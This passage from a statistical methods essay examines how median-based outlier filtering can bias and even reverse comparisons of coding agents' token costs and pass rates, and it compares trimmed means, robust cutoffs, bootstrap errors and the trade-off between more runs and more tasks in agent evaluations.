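### When the bias cancels

Suppose the token counts per run in two conditions are lognormal with a log-spread of 0.30, and the median is 2.0 million tokens for condition A and 2.2 million for condition B. The true means are 2.09 and 2.30 million, so A uses 9.1% fewer tokens. The filter lowers both means by 5.8%, to 1.97 and 2.17 million, so A still uses 9.1% fewer. The absolute saving falls from 0.21 to 0.20 million tokens per run.

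When a comparison covers several tasks, the filter can slightly distort the overall difference even if each task has the same spread in both conditions. Suppose two tasks each average 2 million tokens on messier code. The first has a log-spread of 0.20 and uses the same number of tokens on cleaner code. The second has a log-spread of 0.66 and uses 20% fewer tokens on cleaner code. The true reduction over both tasks is 10%. But the filter lowers the second task's mean by a quarter and barely changes the first's, so the second task counts for less in the total and the reduction appears to be 8.6%.

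The two conditions also need the same number of runs, because the filter lowers the mean less when there are few runs. At a log-spread of 0.30, an evaluator who ran two identical agents, one three times per task and the other fifty times, would find a difference of almost 2% between them. Trivedi and Schmitt avoided this in their main comparison by using ten runs for each condition.

### How the filter can reverse a comparison

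Now suppose that A and B have the same median but B's runs are more uneven:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-spread | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Median (million tokens) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| True mean | 2.09 | 2.27 |
| Runs dropped | 9.9% | 29.2% |
| Filtered mean | 1.97 | 1.90 |

A's true mean cost is 7.7% lower than B's, but its filtered mean is 4.0% higher. This happens because the filter drops almost three times as many runs from B as from A, and most of the runs it drops from B are expensive. An evaluator who trusted the filtered means would choose B, which actually costs more, and extra runs would only make that wrong result look more certain.

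A much smaller gap in spread can also change the sign of the difference between A and B. If A has a log-spread of 0.30 and B has 0.35, A's true mean is 1.6% lower than B's, but its filtered mean is 1.2% higher. Ten runs are far too few to detect this gap, since they typically give an estimate of the log-spread that is off by about a quarter, so an evaluator cannot confirm from one pair of cells that the bias cancels.

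The problem is most serious for changes that prevent runaway runs, such as a loop detector or a clearer error message, which may do little for a typical run. Suppose an agent uses 2 million tokens in nine runs out of ten but gets into a loop in the tenth and uses 10 million, for a mean of 2.8 million. If a developer adds a check that catches the loop and all ten runs then use 2 million, the mean falls by 29%. The filter removes the looping run from the first condition and nothing from the second, so both filtered means are 2 million and the comparison shows no reduction.

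Cleaner code could have a similar effect. Trivedi and Schmitt found that the agent returned to files it had already edited more often in messier code. If that sometimes leads to very long runs, the filter removed more tokens from the messier side, and the true saving is larger than the published one. But the published saving could also be too large, because cleaning up a long function often splits it into several smaller ones, and an agent may occasionally have to search through many of them.

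### Why the error bars are too narrow

Filtering makes runs look more consistent than they are. At a log-spread of 0.30, the standard deviation is 32% of the median for all runs but 23% for the runs the filter keeps. The usual standard error of the mean (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs) therefore falls from about 10% of the median for ten unfiltered runs to about 8% for the nine that typically remain after filtering.

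That 8% is calculated as if the limits were fixed, but the evaluator calculates them from the same ten runs. The upper limit rises and falls with the median, so the filter keeps more of the expensive runs when the median happens to be high and fewer when it happens to be low. Including this variation raises the standard error of the filtered mean to about 11% of the median (using a formula for large cells, which is approximate for ten runs). The filtered mean is therefore slightly noisier than the plain mean, although its error bars are narrower.

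Narrow error bars produce false positives. If two conditions have identical lognormal distributions and the evaluator filters each separately, an ordinary test at the 5% level will show a significant difference in about 18% of experiments at a log-spread of 0.30, and in about 35% at 0.50. These rates also assume large cells. Trivedi and Schmitt report their differences without error bars, so the problem does not affect their published figures, but a margin of error calculated from the filtered runs would be too narrow.

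### Filtering each condition separately or both together

Psychologists have argued about whether to filter each condition separately or apply one set of limits to the pooled data. André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher’s Hypothesis*, surveyed recent papers in a leading psychology journal and found that both practices were common. In simulations and a re-analysis of existing data, filtering within conditions produced false-positive rates as high as 43%. André concluded that the rule for excluding data should ignore the distinction the researcher wants to test.

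Pooling the runs from both conditions to set shared limits helps when the conditions are identical. The shared limits still vary by chance, but they shift both averages in the same direction, so most of the error cancels in the difference. Limits set separately for each condition vary independently and add noise to the difference that the usual standard error omits.

Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, replied that André had simulated only groups with identical distributions. Karch kept most of André's design, which drew data from normal distributions, normal distributions with added outliers, and lognormal distributions. The filters removed values too far from the rest, using three measures of distance with three cutoffs each. Karch then raised one group's values by 0.8, a large effect by psychologists' conventions, and in half the conditions gave that group four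 times the variance. Karch simulated 100,000 experiments for each combination of settings, with sample sizes from 50 to 10,000.

Without filtering, the estimated difference was almost exactly right on average, and 93% to 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. With pooled filtering, it was usually too small. In the worst case, the bias was −115%, enough to reverse which group appeared to have the larger values. In one lognormal setting, the estimated difference was 16% too small at every sample size. The share of confidence intervals that contained the true difference fell from 86% in the smallest samples to 0% in the largest, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong number.

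The estimates shrink because shared limits remove more of the high values from the group with larger values and more of the low values from the other group, which moves the averages towards each other. The same would happen with agents. Suppose both conditions have a log-spread of 0.30 and condition A uses 20% fewer tokens than condition B. If the evaluator filters all the runs around their shared median, the reduction appears to be only 13%. Filtering each condition separately gives the correct 20%.

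Filtering can also make a biased result look more convincing. In another of Karch's lognormal settings, the filter made the estimated difference 11% too small but raised the chance of a statistically significant result from 55% to 95%. The filter removed the largest values from both groups, which made the standard error too small.

Karch also simulated groups with no real difference but unequal variances. The false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% without filtering, but ranged from 5% to 100% with pooled filtering. In one lognormal example, dropping values more than three standard deviations from the mean gave a rate of 61%. The wider group had more high values above the shared limit, so filtering lowered its mean more.

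In *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, Villanova (2023) defends filtering each condition separately when pooling them would make selection bias worse. More broadly, Villanova argues that researchers have to consider how the unwanted values arose. By that standard, Berger and Kiefer's simulations with artificial outliers are a fair guide to data containing faults, but a poorer one to an agent whose long runs are normal.

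Trivedi and Schmitt filter each side of each task separately, a practice André criticises. Separate filtering preserves the percentage difference when the spreads are equal, but it makes ordinary significance tests unreliable. Pooling the two sides would not solve the problem of unequal spreads. In the example with log-spreads of 0.30 and 0.50, both medians are 2 million, so separate and pooled filters use the same limits and both reverse the comparison.

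The psychologists' error rates do not apply directly to agents, because Karch's smallest samples had 50 observations and the filters' limits were based on the spread of the data instead of a fixed percentage from the median. The mechanisms still apply, since they depend only on skewed data and on limits that remove more from one condition than from the other. Karch advises researchers to correct or delete values they can identify as errors, and otherwise to use statistical methods designed for data with outliers.

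### What happens to the pass rate

Dropping whole runs can also distort a comparison of pass rates. Suppose two agents each succeed in eight runs out of ten. The first agent's two failures are long loops, so the filter drops them and the pass rate becomes 100%. The second agent's failures are of ordinary length and its two longest runs are successes, so the filter drops those successes and leaves six out of eight, or 75%. The agents now appear to differ by 25 percentage points.

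The outcome of an expensive run is hard to guess, even if it never finished. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared coding harnesses that used the same model and checked what agents had produced when the time limit stopped them. Of the 81 stopped runs, 22 had already produced a correct fix.

Trivedi and Schmitt report a pass rate 0.9 points lower on cleaner code, and they take this as evidence that cleanliness does not affect whether the agent completes its task. That difference excludes the runs the filter dropped. Suppose the filter dropped the same number of runs from each side, and those runs had an average pass rate of 90% on cleaner code and 80% on messier code. With them included, the overall pass rate would be about 0.2 points higher on cleaner code.

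That would still be close to zero, so the general conclusion holds even if the dropped runs differ moderately between conditions. But the published figures alone allow a true difference anywhere from about −10 to +9 points, with the extremes reached if every dropped run failed in one condition and passed in the other. Such extremes are very unlikely, and publishing the dropped runs' pass rates would rule them out.

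### Rereading the token savings

The table shows the change from messier to cleaner code, after filtering, for all 33 tasks and for the three groups of tasks.

| | All tasks (33) | Complicated code (13) | Several modules (14) | Controls (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | −7.1% | +1.8% | −10.7% | +3.8% |
| Distinct files read | +3.2% | +11.2% | −0.6% | +2.0% |
| Returns to edited files | −33.8% | −20.2% | −50.8% | −75.0% |
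| Lines edited | −3.2% | −9.3% | +2.2% | +12.0% |
| Pass rate (percentage points) | −0.9 | +0.1 | −2.6 | 0.0 |

Output tokens fell by 8.5%, characters of reasoning by 11.1% and conversation turns by 7.0%. Nearly all the reduction in input tokens came from the tasks that required changes in several modules.

One of those savings came on a task involving two functions in BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java programs. In the messier version, each function handled every type of instruction in several hundred lines. The cleaner version replaced each with a short function that passes the work to about ten named helpers. The agent used 35% fewer input tokens and 32% fewer turns on the cleaner version, plausibly because it could search for the helper it needed. In a Genie task, the clean-up left the main logic in place and added helpers around it, and the agent used 8% more input tokens.

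How much the filter changed the overall 7.1% depends on the spread on each side. If all tasks had the same pair of spreads, the published figure would correspond to these true savings:

| Log-spread on cleaner code | Log-spread on messier code | True saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 12.3% |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 9.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 7.1% |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 4.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.6% |

The CKAN task with the very wide spread is the only one with published ranges for both conditions, and its two spreads look similar. The cheapest run on cleaner code was 22% cheaper than the cheapest run on the other code, and the most expensive runs differed by 26% in the same direction. Both figures are close to the published saving of 24% for that task. If other tasks followed this pattern, the bias would mostly cancel. But each end of a range is a single run, and Trivedi and Schmitt presumably chose this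 task because it was extreme.

The six control tasks cannot show whether the filter's bias cancels in the other tasks. Their code is the same on both sides, so the agent should use the same number of tokens, and Trivedi and Schmitt treat the small difference as a check on their procedure. With ten runs per side, a log-spread of 0.30 and tasks of equal size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7%, so +3.8% is unremarkable. More importantly, the same code should produce the same spread on both sides, so the filter's bias would cancel in the controls even if it did not cancel elsewhere.

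### How consistent the savings are

The changes in input tokens on the 27 main tasks ranged from −47% to +44%, with a median of −4.5%. Both the 24% saving and the 44% increase came from CKAN. If cleanliness had no effect on any task and the log-spread were 0.30, chance would spread 27 results over roughly 65 percentage points. The actual range is 91 points, so it is likely that the true effect differs between tasks, that some tasks have much noisier runs, or both.

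The agent used fewer input tokens on cleaner code in 16 of the 27 tasks and more in 11. By a two-sided sign test, a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 44% of the time, so the result doesn't show that cleaner code helps on most tasks. But the test doesn't account for the size of each change, and the headline figure is about the total. A few large savings can outweigh many small increases, and a company with a similar mix of tasks would still save money.

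It is less certain that the saving would appear on other tasks. For these 33 tasks, 7.1% is larger than chance would usually produce, because the random error in the total difference would be about 3 percentage points if all tasks were the same size and had a log-spread of 0.30. The error would be larger if a few large tasks dominated. To generalise to new tasks, an evaluator must also allow for the differences between tasks. Their standard deviation, estimated from the range of 91 points, is about 23 points, so the average of 27 tasks has a standard error of about 4.4 points, and a saving of 7.1% is only 1.6 times that.

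For comparison, Assunção (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, changed the instruction file that a coding agent reads before starting work and kept the code and tasks fixed. The study covered 22 tasks and 732 runs. An outdated test command led Claude Sonnet 5.5 to make about two extra tool calls per run, a third more than with the correct command. Assunção could not detect a difference for two other kinds of outdated instruction. Although tool calls and tokens are different measures, an effect of 7% is much smaller than the one Assunção detected.

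The savings also vary between codebases. In the paper's results, the agent used more input tokens on the cleaner side in three of the six pairs, by 1.2%, 1.3% and 5.2%. In two of those three, it also produced more output tokens. These results contradict the company's article, in which Schmitt and colleagues state that the cleaner side of every pair was measurably less expensive. One private codebase had a saving of 29.0%, so it contributed heavily to the overall result.

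Trivedi and Schmitt's follow-up experiment on comments changed some of these figures considerably:

| Codebase | Input tokens, original code | Input tokens, comments made alike |
|---|---|---|
| sonar-caas-poc | +1.2% | −18.0% |
| sonar-sca | +1.3% | −8.5% |
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | −29.0% | −30.6% |
| Genie | +5.2% | +3.0% |

The cleaner side of the first codebase originally had about 8,200 more lines of comments, so removing them gave the agent less to read. Trivedi and Schmitt adjusted for the size of the files the agent read and still found a saving of 13.0%. They conclude that comments do not explain the difference between cleaner and messier code, but decline to conclude that the original experiment understated the benefit, because the editing was partly manual and the results were noisy. Their caution is reasonable because, with five or six tasks per pair and only five runs per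 side in the follow-up, the change between the two experiments has a random error of around 10 percentage points, even before allowing for a few tasks dominating a codebase's results.

The fall in returns to edited files is more robust. Returns fell in all six pairs, by between about 7% in CKAN and 69% in BCEL. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each pair, all six would agree only about 3% of the time. The fall is also probably too large for the filter to explain. If the filter dropped 9.7% of the runs on each side, the dropped cleaner runs would have to average more returns than the dropped messier ones to cancel the difference, by about three times the average number of returns in a messier run.

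A much smaller gap would cancel the saving in input tokens. At a log-spread of 0.30, dropped runs use about 1.6 times as many tokens as the average kept run. If the dropped messier runs used 1.6 times that average and the dropped cleaner runs used 2.3 times, the unfiltered totals for the two sides would be about equal. A few very long runs could produce that difference.

### What the unfiltered data would settle

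Trivedi and Schmitt could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the results of each run, without running the agent again. Their paper plots the runs of the 27 main tasks as smoothed curves, which show roughly how the results spread but not the values needed to recalculate the totals. The company's article refers readers to the paper for details and doesn't offer a data set. The company says it plans to test more models and harnesses, which would show how widely the result applies but wouldn't correct the original averages.

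The most useful addition would be an unfiltered version of the main results table. If input tokens still fell by about 7%, the choice of filter would hardly affect the main result. A larger reduction would suggest that cleaner code prevents some very long runs. If the reduction disappeared, the published figure would apply only to runs near the median, and a company could not use it to predict its bill.

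The number of runs dropped from each condition would also help readers judge the comparison. If the filter removed 32 runs from each, the spreads are probably similar, although one condition could still have more extreme runs. If it removed 45 from one and 19 from the other, the two averages cover quite different shares of the runs. The token count and test result of each dropped run would show how much the filter removed from each condition and whether it changed the pass rates.

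A small number of missing runs can leave a cost comparison undecided. Arjmandi planned 800 runs, but 58 of the runs using Anthropic's service left no usage record. From the recorded usage, Claude Opus 4.8 cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task in an independent harness as in Anthropic's own. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness the missing spending belonged to. Arjmandi published that range and left open which harness cost less. Trivedi and Schmitt dropped about 64 runs but had recorded the token counts, so they could calculate the unfiltered difference exactly.

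## Other ways to summarise uneven runs

An evaluator can limit the influence of one very long run without a median filter. Statisticians have several summaries for this purpose, which give different results for the same runs because they estimate different quantities.

### How the alternatives work

The ten runs in the earlier example used 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.6, 3.4 and 5.8 million tokens. Their plain mean is 2.50 million and their median is 2.10 million.

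A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the runs from each end and averages the rest. Trimming 10% from each end of the ten runs removes the lowest, 1.4 million, and the highest, 5.8 million. The other eight average 2.23 million.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest 25% and highest 25% of runs and averages the rest. A quarter of ten runs is 2.5, so the evaluator drops two runs from each end and counts the next run at each end at half weight. The mean is then (0.5 × 1.8 + 1.9 + 2.0 + 2.2 + 2.3 + 0.5 × 2.6) ÷ 5, or 2.12 million.

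A winsorized mean keeps the extreme runs in the average but replaces their values with less extreme ones. At 10%, the lowest run takes the value of the second lowest (1.6 million) and the highest takes the value of the second highest (3.4 million). The mean of all ten runs is then 2.28 million.

The geometric mean averages the logarithms and converts the result back, which gives 2.29 million. It is most useful for ratios. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents write fast code for graphics processors, gives the example of one program that runs at half its original speed and another that runs at double. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which looks like an improvement, while the geometric mean is 1.

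Two further rules set limits from the data, as a median filter does, but widen them when the runs are more uneven. The first uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the runs from their median. In the example, the MAD is 0.4 million. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The rule keeps runs within three scaled MADs of the median, or 1.78 million either side. This gives limits of 0.32 and 3.88 million, so only the run at 5.8 million is dropped.

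The second rule, Tukey's fences, uses the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. It drops any value that is below the lower quartile or above the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. Statistical programs calculate quartiles in slightly different ways. A common method puts them at 1.825 and 2.525 million here, so the upper fence is 3.575 million and again only the 5.8 million value is dropped.

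The table compares the summaries. The third column gives the gap between each summary and the true mean in a large lognormal cell with a log-spread of 0.30. The last column gives the largest number of runs, out of ten, that could grow without limit while the summary stayed bounded.

| Summary | Ten-run example (million tokens) | Gap from true mean | Extreme runs withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
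| 10% winsorized mean | 2.28 | −1.4% | 1 |
| Cut at three scaled MADs | 2.13 | −1.8% | 4 |
| Cut at Tukey's fences | 2.13 | −2.1% | 2 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 2.23 | −2.5% | 1 |
| Interquartile mean | 2.12 | −3.8% | 2 |
| Median | 2.10 | −4.4% | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 2.29 | −4.4% | 0 |
| 50% median filter | 1.98 | −5.8% | 4 |

### What the summaries estimate

Only the plain mean estimates the average cost of a run. In a lognormal cell, the median and the geometric mean both estimate the cost of a typical run, but the geometric mean is more precise. With ten runs and a log-spread of 0.30, it is typically off by 9.5%, and the median by about 11%. The two diverge when the data are not lognormal. In the ten-run example, the single long run raises the geometric mean to 2.29 million but leaves the median at 2.10 million.

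An evaluator can estimate the mean from a geometric mean by multiplying it by e^(s²/2), where s is the log-spread. The ten runs have a log-spread of 0.41, so the estimate is 2.49 million, very close to the plain mean. But the conversion assumes the lognormal model, so it can fail when an agent sometimes loops. If nine runs use 2 million tokens each and the tenth uses 20 million, the mean is 3.80 million but the conversion gives only 3.28 million.

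The trimmed and interquartile means fall between the median and the mean. In a lognormal cell, every run at 1.5 times the median is matched by one at two-thirds of the median, and the two average 1.08 times the median. Trimming the same share from both ends removes runs in matched pairs, so the pairs that remain still average above the median.

Trimming in pairs also makes comparisons more reliable. In the earlier example of two conditions with log-spreads of 0.30 and 0.50, the median filter reversed the order of the two means. The 10% trimmed means, 2.04 and 2.11 million, are in the right order but differ by 3.4% instead of the true 7.7%. The MAD and Tukey cuts give almost the same result, because their limits widen for the more uneven condition. The medians of the two conditions are equal.

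None of the trimming rules can detect a change that affects only rare runs. If one run in ten gets stuck in a loop and uses 10 million tokens while the others use 2 million, preventing the loop lowers the mean by 29% and the geometric mean by 15%. Every other summary in the table stays at 2 million.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure a summary's resistance to extreme values by its breakdown point, the largest share of the data that can take arbitrary values without moving the summary arbitrarily far. It is zero for the plain mean, 10% for the 10% trimmed and winsorized means, 25% for the interquartile mean and 50% for the median. These figures are for large samples, and the share can be slightly lower with ten runs.

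If the largest run in the example had used 58 million tokens instead of 5.8 million, the plain mean would rise from 2.50 to 7.72 million and the geometric mean from 2.29 to 2.88 million. Like the plain mean, the geometric mean has a breakdown point of zero, but it rises less because a tenfold increase in one run adds only a tenth of ln(10) to the average logarithm. The other summaries would not change.

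The 50% median filter has the same high breakdown point as the median because its limits depend only on the median, but it is the most biased summary in the table. A breakdown point measures how well a summary resists corrupted values, such as a faulty usage record, not how accurate it is when all the values are genuine.

### Standard errors after trimming

An evaluator can calculate the standard error of a trimmed mean directly. Applying the usual formula to the remaining runs gives too small a value because it ignores the discarded runs. Karen Yuen's method, published in 1974, sums the squared distances of the winsorized values from the winsorized mean, divides by h(h − 1), where h is the number of runs left after trimming, and takes the square root.

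For the ten runs, the squared distances add up to 4.00 and h is 8, so the standard error is √(4.00 ÷ 56), or 0.27 million tokens. The usual formula applied to the eight remaining runs gives 0.20 million. Yuen's method works because the evaluator decides in advance how many runs to drop. The winsorized values then account for how the second-lowest and second-highest runs, which mark the edges of the trimmed data, would vary between samples.

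With a median filter, a MAD cut or Tukey's fences, the number of dropped runs also changes from sample to sample. No equally simple formula accounts for this variation, so the evaluator has to estimate its effect by resampling.

The bootstrap is the standard tool. The evaluator draws ten runs at random from the original ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator applies the entire procedure, including the filter, to the new set, then repeats both the draw and the procedure several thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

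Filtering once and resampling only the remaining runs is a mistake, because which runs the filter keeps can change from draw to draw. Repeating the filter on every draw captures this instability. In the original example, the filter's upper limit is 3.15 million tokens, so filtering first would exclude the 3.4-million-token run from every draw. One possible draw from all ten runs is 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.3, 2.6, 2.6, 3.4 and 5.8 million. Its median is 2.3 million and its upper limit is 3.45 million, so the filter keeps the 3.4-million-token run, and the filtered mean is 2.28 million, compared with 1.98 million in the original example.

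With so few runs, the bootstrap interval for the plain mean depends heavily on the 5.8-million-token run, which about 35% of resamples will leave out and 26% will include at least twice. A long run that happens once in fifty attempts will probably be missing from the original ten, and resampling cannot add it. The bootstrap also does not correct the filter's bias.

### How recent studies compare costs

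Studies of agent costs in 2026 use several of these methods, usually across different tasks instead of repeated runs of the same task. Most run each task once per condition and compare the two results. This pairing removes the variation due to task size, which is far larger than the effect of most changes.

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, tested whether deleting old text from a coding agent's history saves money. They tried 42 ways of deleting it with two agents on 100 tasks, for 8,400 runs. They also ran each agent five times per task without deletion, for another 1,000 runs, because they expected the results to vary even at temperature 0.

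They chose medians for cost and run length because both had long tails and some runs stopped at a limit of 200 turns. For each method of deletion, they took the median over the 100 tasks, divided it by the median of each of the five runs of the benchmark without deletion, and averaged the ratios. Their paired bootstrap drew 100 tasks with replacement 10,000 times, keeping each task's results with and without deletion together.

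Whether deleting old text lowered estimated costs depended on the price of cached tokens. With every input token at full price, costs fell in 26 of the 42 comparisons that kept the two latest turns intact. With a discount for cached tokens, costs fell in none and rose significantly in 26, because deleting old text changes the beginning of the prompt and the provider can't reuse its stored work from that point on.

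The median is also a limited guide to the total bill because it describes only the middle task. A method could halve the cost of the 20 most expensive tasks and leave the median unchanged. In some configurations, the median run reached the limit of 200 turns, so the researchers could not report a change in length.

*FlowPlan* uses the mean as its main measure of token use. It tests a method of the same name, in which the agent plans a repair on a diagram of the function before editing the code. The paper uses a paired permutation test, which assumes that if the method had no effect, the labels on each task's two results would be interchangeable. The researchers randomly swapped the labels within each task and recalculated the mean difference 200,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

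The researchers made 40 such comparisons. At the 5% level, about two would appear significant by chance even if no method had any effect, so the researchers applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. The method had a lower mean token count than the ordinary agent in all 12 comparisons between them, and ten of the reductions were significant.

The paper also lists medians, which sometimes lead to a different conclusion from the means. On a set of security repairs with Claude Sonnet 5, the version that uses control-flow diagrams averaged 642,000 tokens per task, 6% fewer than the ordinary agent's 681,000. Its median was 503,000, 10% more than the ordinary agent's 459,000, so reporting only the mean or only the median would leave out part of the result. The reduction in the mean was not statistically significant, but the pattern is what one would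 expect from a method that adds planning work to short tasks and shortens some long ones.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) uses geometric means to measure whether a change, such as an extra tool or a different harness, makes an agent better at speeding up numerical programs or cheaper to run. Its cost ratio is the geometric mean cost over all tasks before the change, divided by the geometric mean cost after it. The ratio includes failed tasks because they also use tokens.

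This ratio gives every task equal weight, whatever its size. If a change halves token use on a task that used 1 million tokens and raises it by 50% on one that used 10 million, the geometric mean falls by 13%, but the total rises from 11 million to 15.5 million. The geometric mean is therefore useful for measuring the typical percentage effect on a task, but not the effect on total token use.

Budanaz and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for each ratio and classify it as different, equivalent or inconclusive. "Equivalent" means that the data rule out a change by a factor of 1.2 or more, so results too noisy to rule out such a change are not mistaken for evidence of no effect. They also give the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that the experiment would have an 80% chance of finding.

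To calculate it in advance, they ran the same agent 20 times on each of four programs with each of two models. The log-spread of token counts ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 at temperature 1 and from 0.39 to 0.80 at temperature 0, well above the 0.3 typical of the bug-fixing studies. The formula for the minimum detectable ratio with one run per task is:

e^(2.8 × √2 × s ÷ √n)

s is the log-spread and n is the number of tasks. With a log-spread of 0.52 and 40 tasks, the ratio is 1.4, so a comparison would probably miss a saving of 10% or 20%. Nine of their 48 comparisons showed a significant change in cost. When they pooled 20 comparisons of one set of written instructions, the cost ratio was 0.99, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.04, which is narrow enough to call the costs equivalent.

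### Timing noise and agent behaviour

Trimming has a longer history in measurements of computer speed. In *MPI Benchmarking Revisited*, Hunold and Carpen-Amarie (2015) studied timings of the Message Passing Interface (MPI), the standard way for programs on a supercomputer to exchange data. They removed timings outside Tukey's fences because background activity by the operating system can slow a measurement at any moment. SKaMPI, an older program for timing MPI, sorts its timings and averages the middle half (the interquartile mean).

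Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, use the MAD to trim outliers. Their benchmark tests whether models can make real software run faster or use less memory, so they measure each program before and after the change. They trim the repeated measurements within each container, then trim the summaries from different containers. They attribute variation within a container to process scheduling and the behaviour of the Python interpreter, and variation between containers to processor state and memory layout.

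In these measurements, the computer repeats the same work each time. If one repetition takes three times as long because the operating system interrupted it, the extra time has almost nothing to do with the program. The researchers want to know how long the code takes without such interruptions, and trimming brings the average closer to that time.

An agent that takes three times as many turns in one run as in the others has done different work, so filtering outliers around the median would remove part of the result. Running time reflects both measurement noise and the agent's behaviour, because a busy server and a long search both make a run slower.

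Studies that time programs written by agents treat repeated timings of a program separately from repeated attempts at writing it. Sarıkayak and colleagues trim the timings of the finished programs but not the results of the agent's attempts at writing them. Zang and colleagues time each program repeatedly after a warm-up, but warn that most of their agent results come from a single attempt and that repeated timing does not make that attempt more representative. They use the interquartile mean as an auxiliary measure of speed gains across different programs, and the geometric mean in their main tables.

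Filtering around the median could discard the runs that show why results vary. Budanaz and colleagues asked a Qwen model 20 times to speed up a program called `kmp`, and the results ranged from about half the original speed to 100 times as fast. Five runs used a textbook algorithm and typically reached 0.9 times the original speed. Four combined lookup tables with parallel processing and typically reached 79 times. The median over all 20 was 9.65 times, so a filter that keeps results within 50% of the median would keep only those between 4.8 and 14.5 times. It would discard typical runs from both groups, although the difference between the algorithms explains most of the variation.

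### More runs or more tasks

An evaluator with money for more runs can repeat the existing tasks or add new ones. Repeating tasks reduces the randomness in each task's result but doesn't show how the effect would differ on other tasks.

For a paired comparison with N tasks and R runs per condition on each task, the variance of the average effect is approximately:

(τ² + 2s²/R) ÷ N

τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across tasks, and s is the log-spread between runs. The standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding tasks reduces the whole variance, but adding runs reduces only the second term in the brackets.

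The next table assumes that the true percentage effects vary by 20% between tasks and that the log-spread is 0.30. The first row has the same numbers of tasks and runs as the study by Trivedi and Schmitt.

| Tasks | Runs per condition | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10 | 660 | 4.2% |
| 33 | 20 | 1,320 | 3.9% |
| 33 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.5% |
| 66 | 10 | 1,320 | 3.0% |
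| 110 | 3 | 660 | 3.0% |
| 330 | 1 | 660 | 2.6% |

Doubling the number of runs per task barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the number of tasks reduces it by 29%. Spreading the original 660 runs over 110 tasks would also give a more precise answer. Under these assumptions, the smallest effect that a 33-task study would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 12%, which is 2.8 times the standard error of 4.2%. If cleaner code truly saves 7% on average, the study would find a statistically significant saving only about 40% of the time.

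These figures apply to an evaluator who wants to generalise to similar tasks. Someone interested only in the original 33 tasks can ignore τ, which lowers the standard error to 2.3%. Doubling the runs would then reduce it by 29%, as much as doubling the tasks does for an evaluator who wants to generalise.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same trade-off for pass rates. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. Treating all five runs of every problem as independent made the confidence interval about half as wide as it should have been for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for claims about the same 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

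Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct intervals by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Repetition helped little because, on average, about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. The models wrote each answer in a single response, usually at a temperature of 0.3, so agents that work over many turns may be less consistent.

The intraclass correlation (ρ) limits how much repeated runs can narrow a confidence interval for new tasks. It is the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from lasting differences between tasks, and even unlimited repetition narrows the interval by at most 1 − √ρ. Zhou and colleagues found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan and colleagues, December 2025) reports 0.30 to 0.77 for agents on the GAIA assistant tasks. Repetition could narrow the interval by up to 45% at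 the low end of that range and 12% at the high end.

A paired comparison of token counts can benefit even more from the first few repeats, because pairing removes the large differences in task size and leaves only the differences in effect. Under the table's assumptions, the correlation for single-run differences is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.18), or 0.18, so unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by 57%. Ten runs per condition provide most of that gain.

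The best number of repeats also depends on the price of a new task, which may need a description, hidden tests and a working container. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for the number that gives the most precision for a fixed budget. Adapted to a comparison of two conditions, it becomes:

R = (s ÷ τ) × √(cost of preparing a task ÷ cost of a run)

With s at 0.30 and τ at 0.20, ten runs per condition are the best choice if preparing a task costs about 44 times as much as a run. At $2 per run, that would be $89 per task, and paying a software engineer to write hidden tests for two versions of a codebase could easily cost more. Trivedi and Schmitt's ten repetitions may therefore have been a sensible use of their budget, even though more tasks would have made the result more general.

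An evaluator can estimate s and τ from a small pilot before choosing. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough on their benchmark. For agents, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex reasoning. The tasks probably explain part of the disagreement, since it takes fewer runs to measure a model's consistency on a problem it nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

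## How much trimming can be defended

A single run can strongly affect the average of a small cell. In the ten-run example, the longest run used 5.8 million of the 25 million tokens (23%), so a reader might reasonably distrust the average.

Rare long runs also make comparisons noisy. Suppose two identical agents normally use 2 million tokens per run, but each run has a one-in-ten chance of getting into a loop and using 10 million. With ten runs each, the agents will have different numbers of loops in about 69% of comparisons, and each extra loop raises an agent's mean by 0.8 million tokens. Trimming the loops removes this false difference between the agents.

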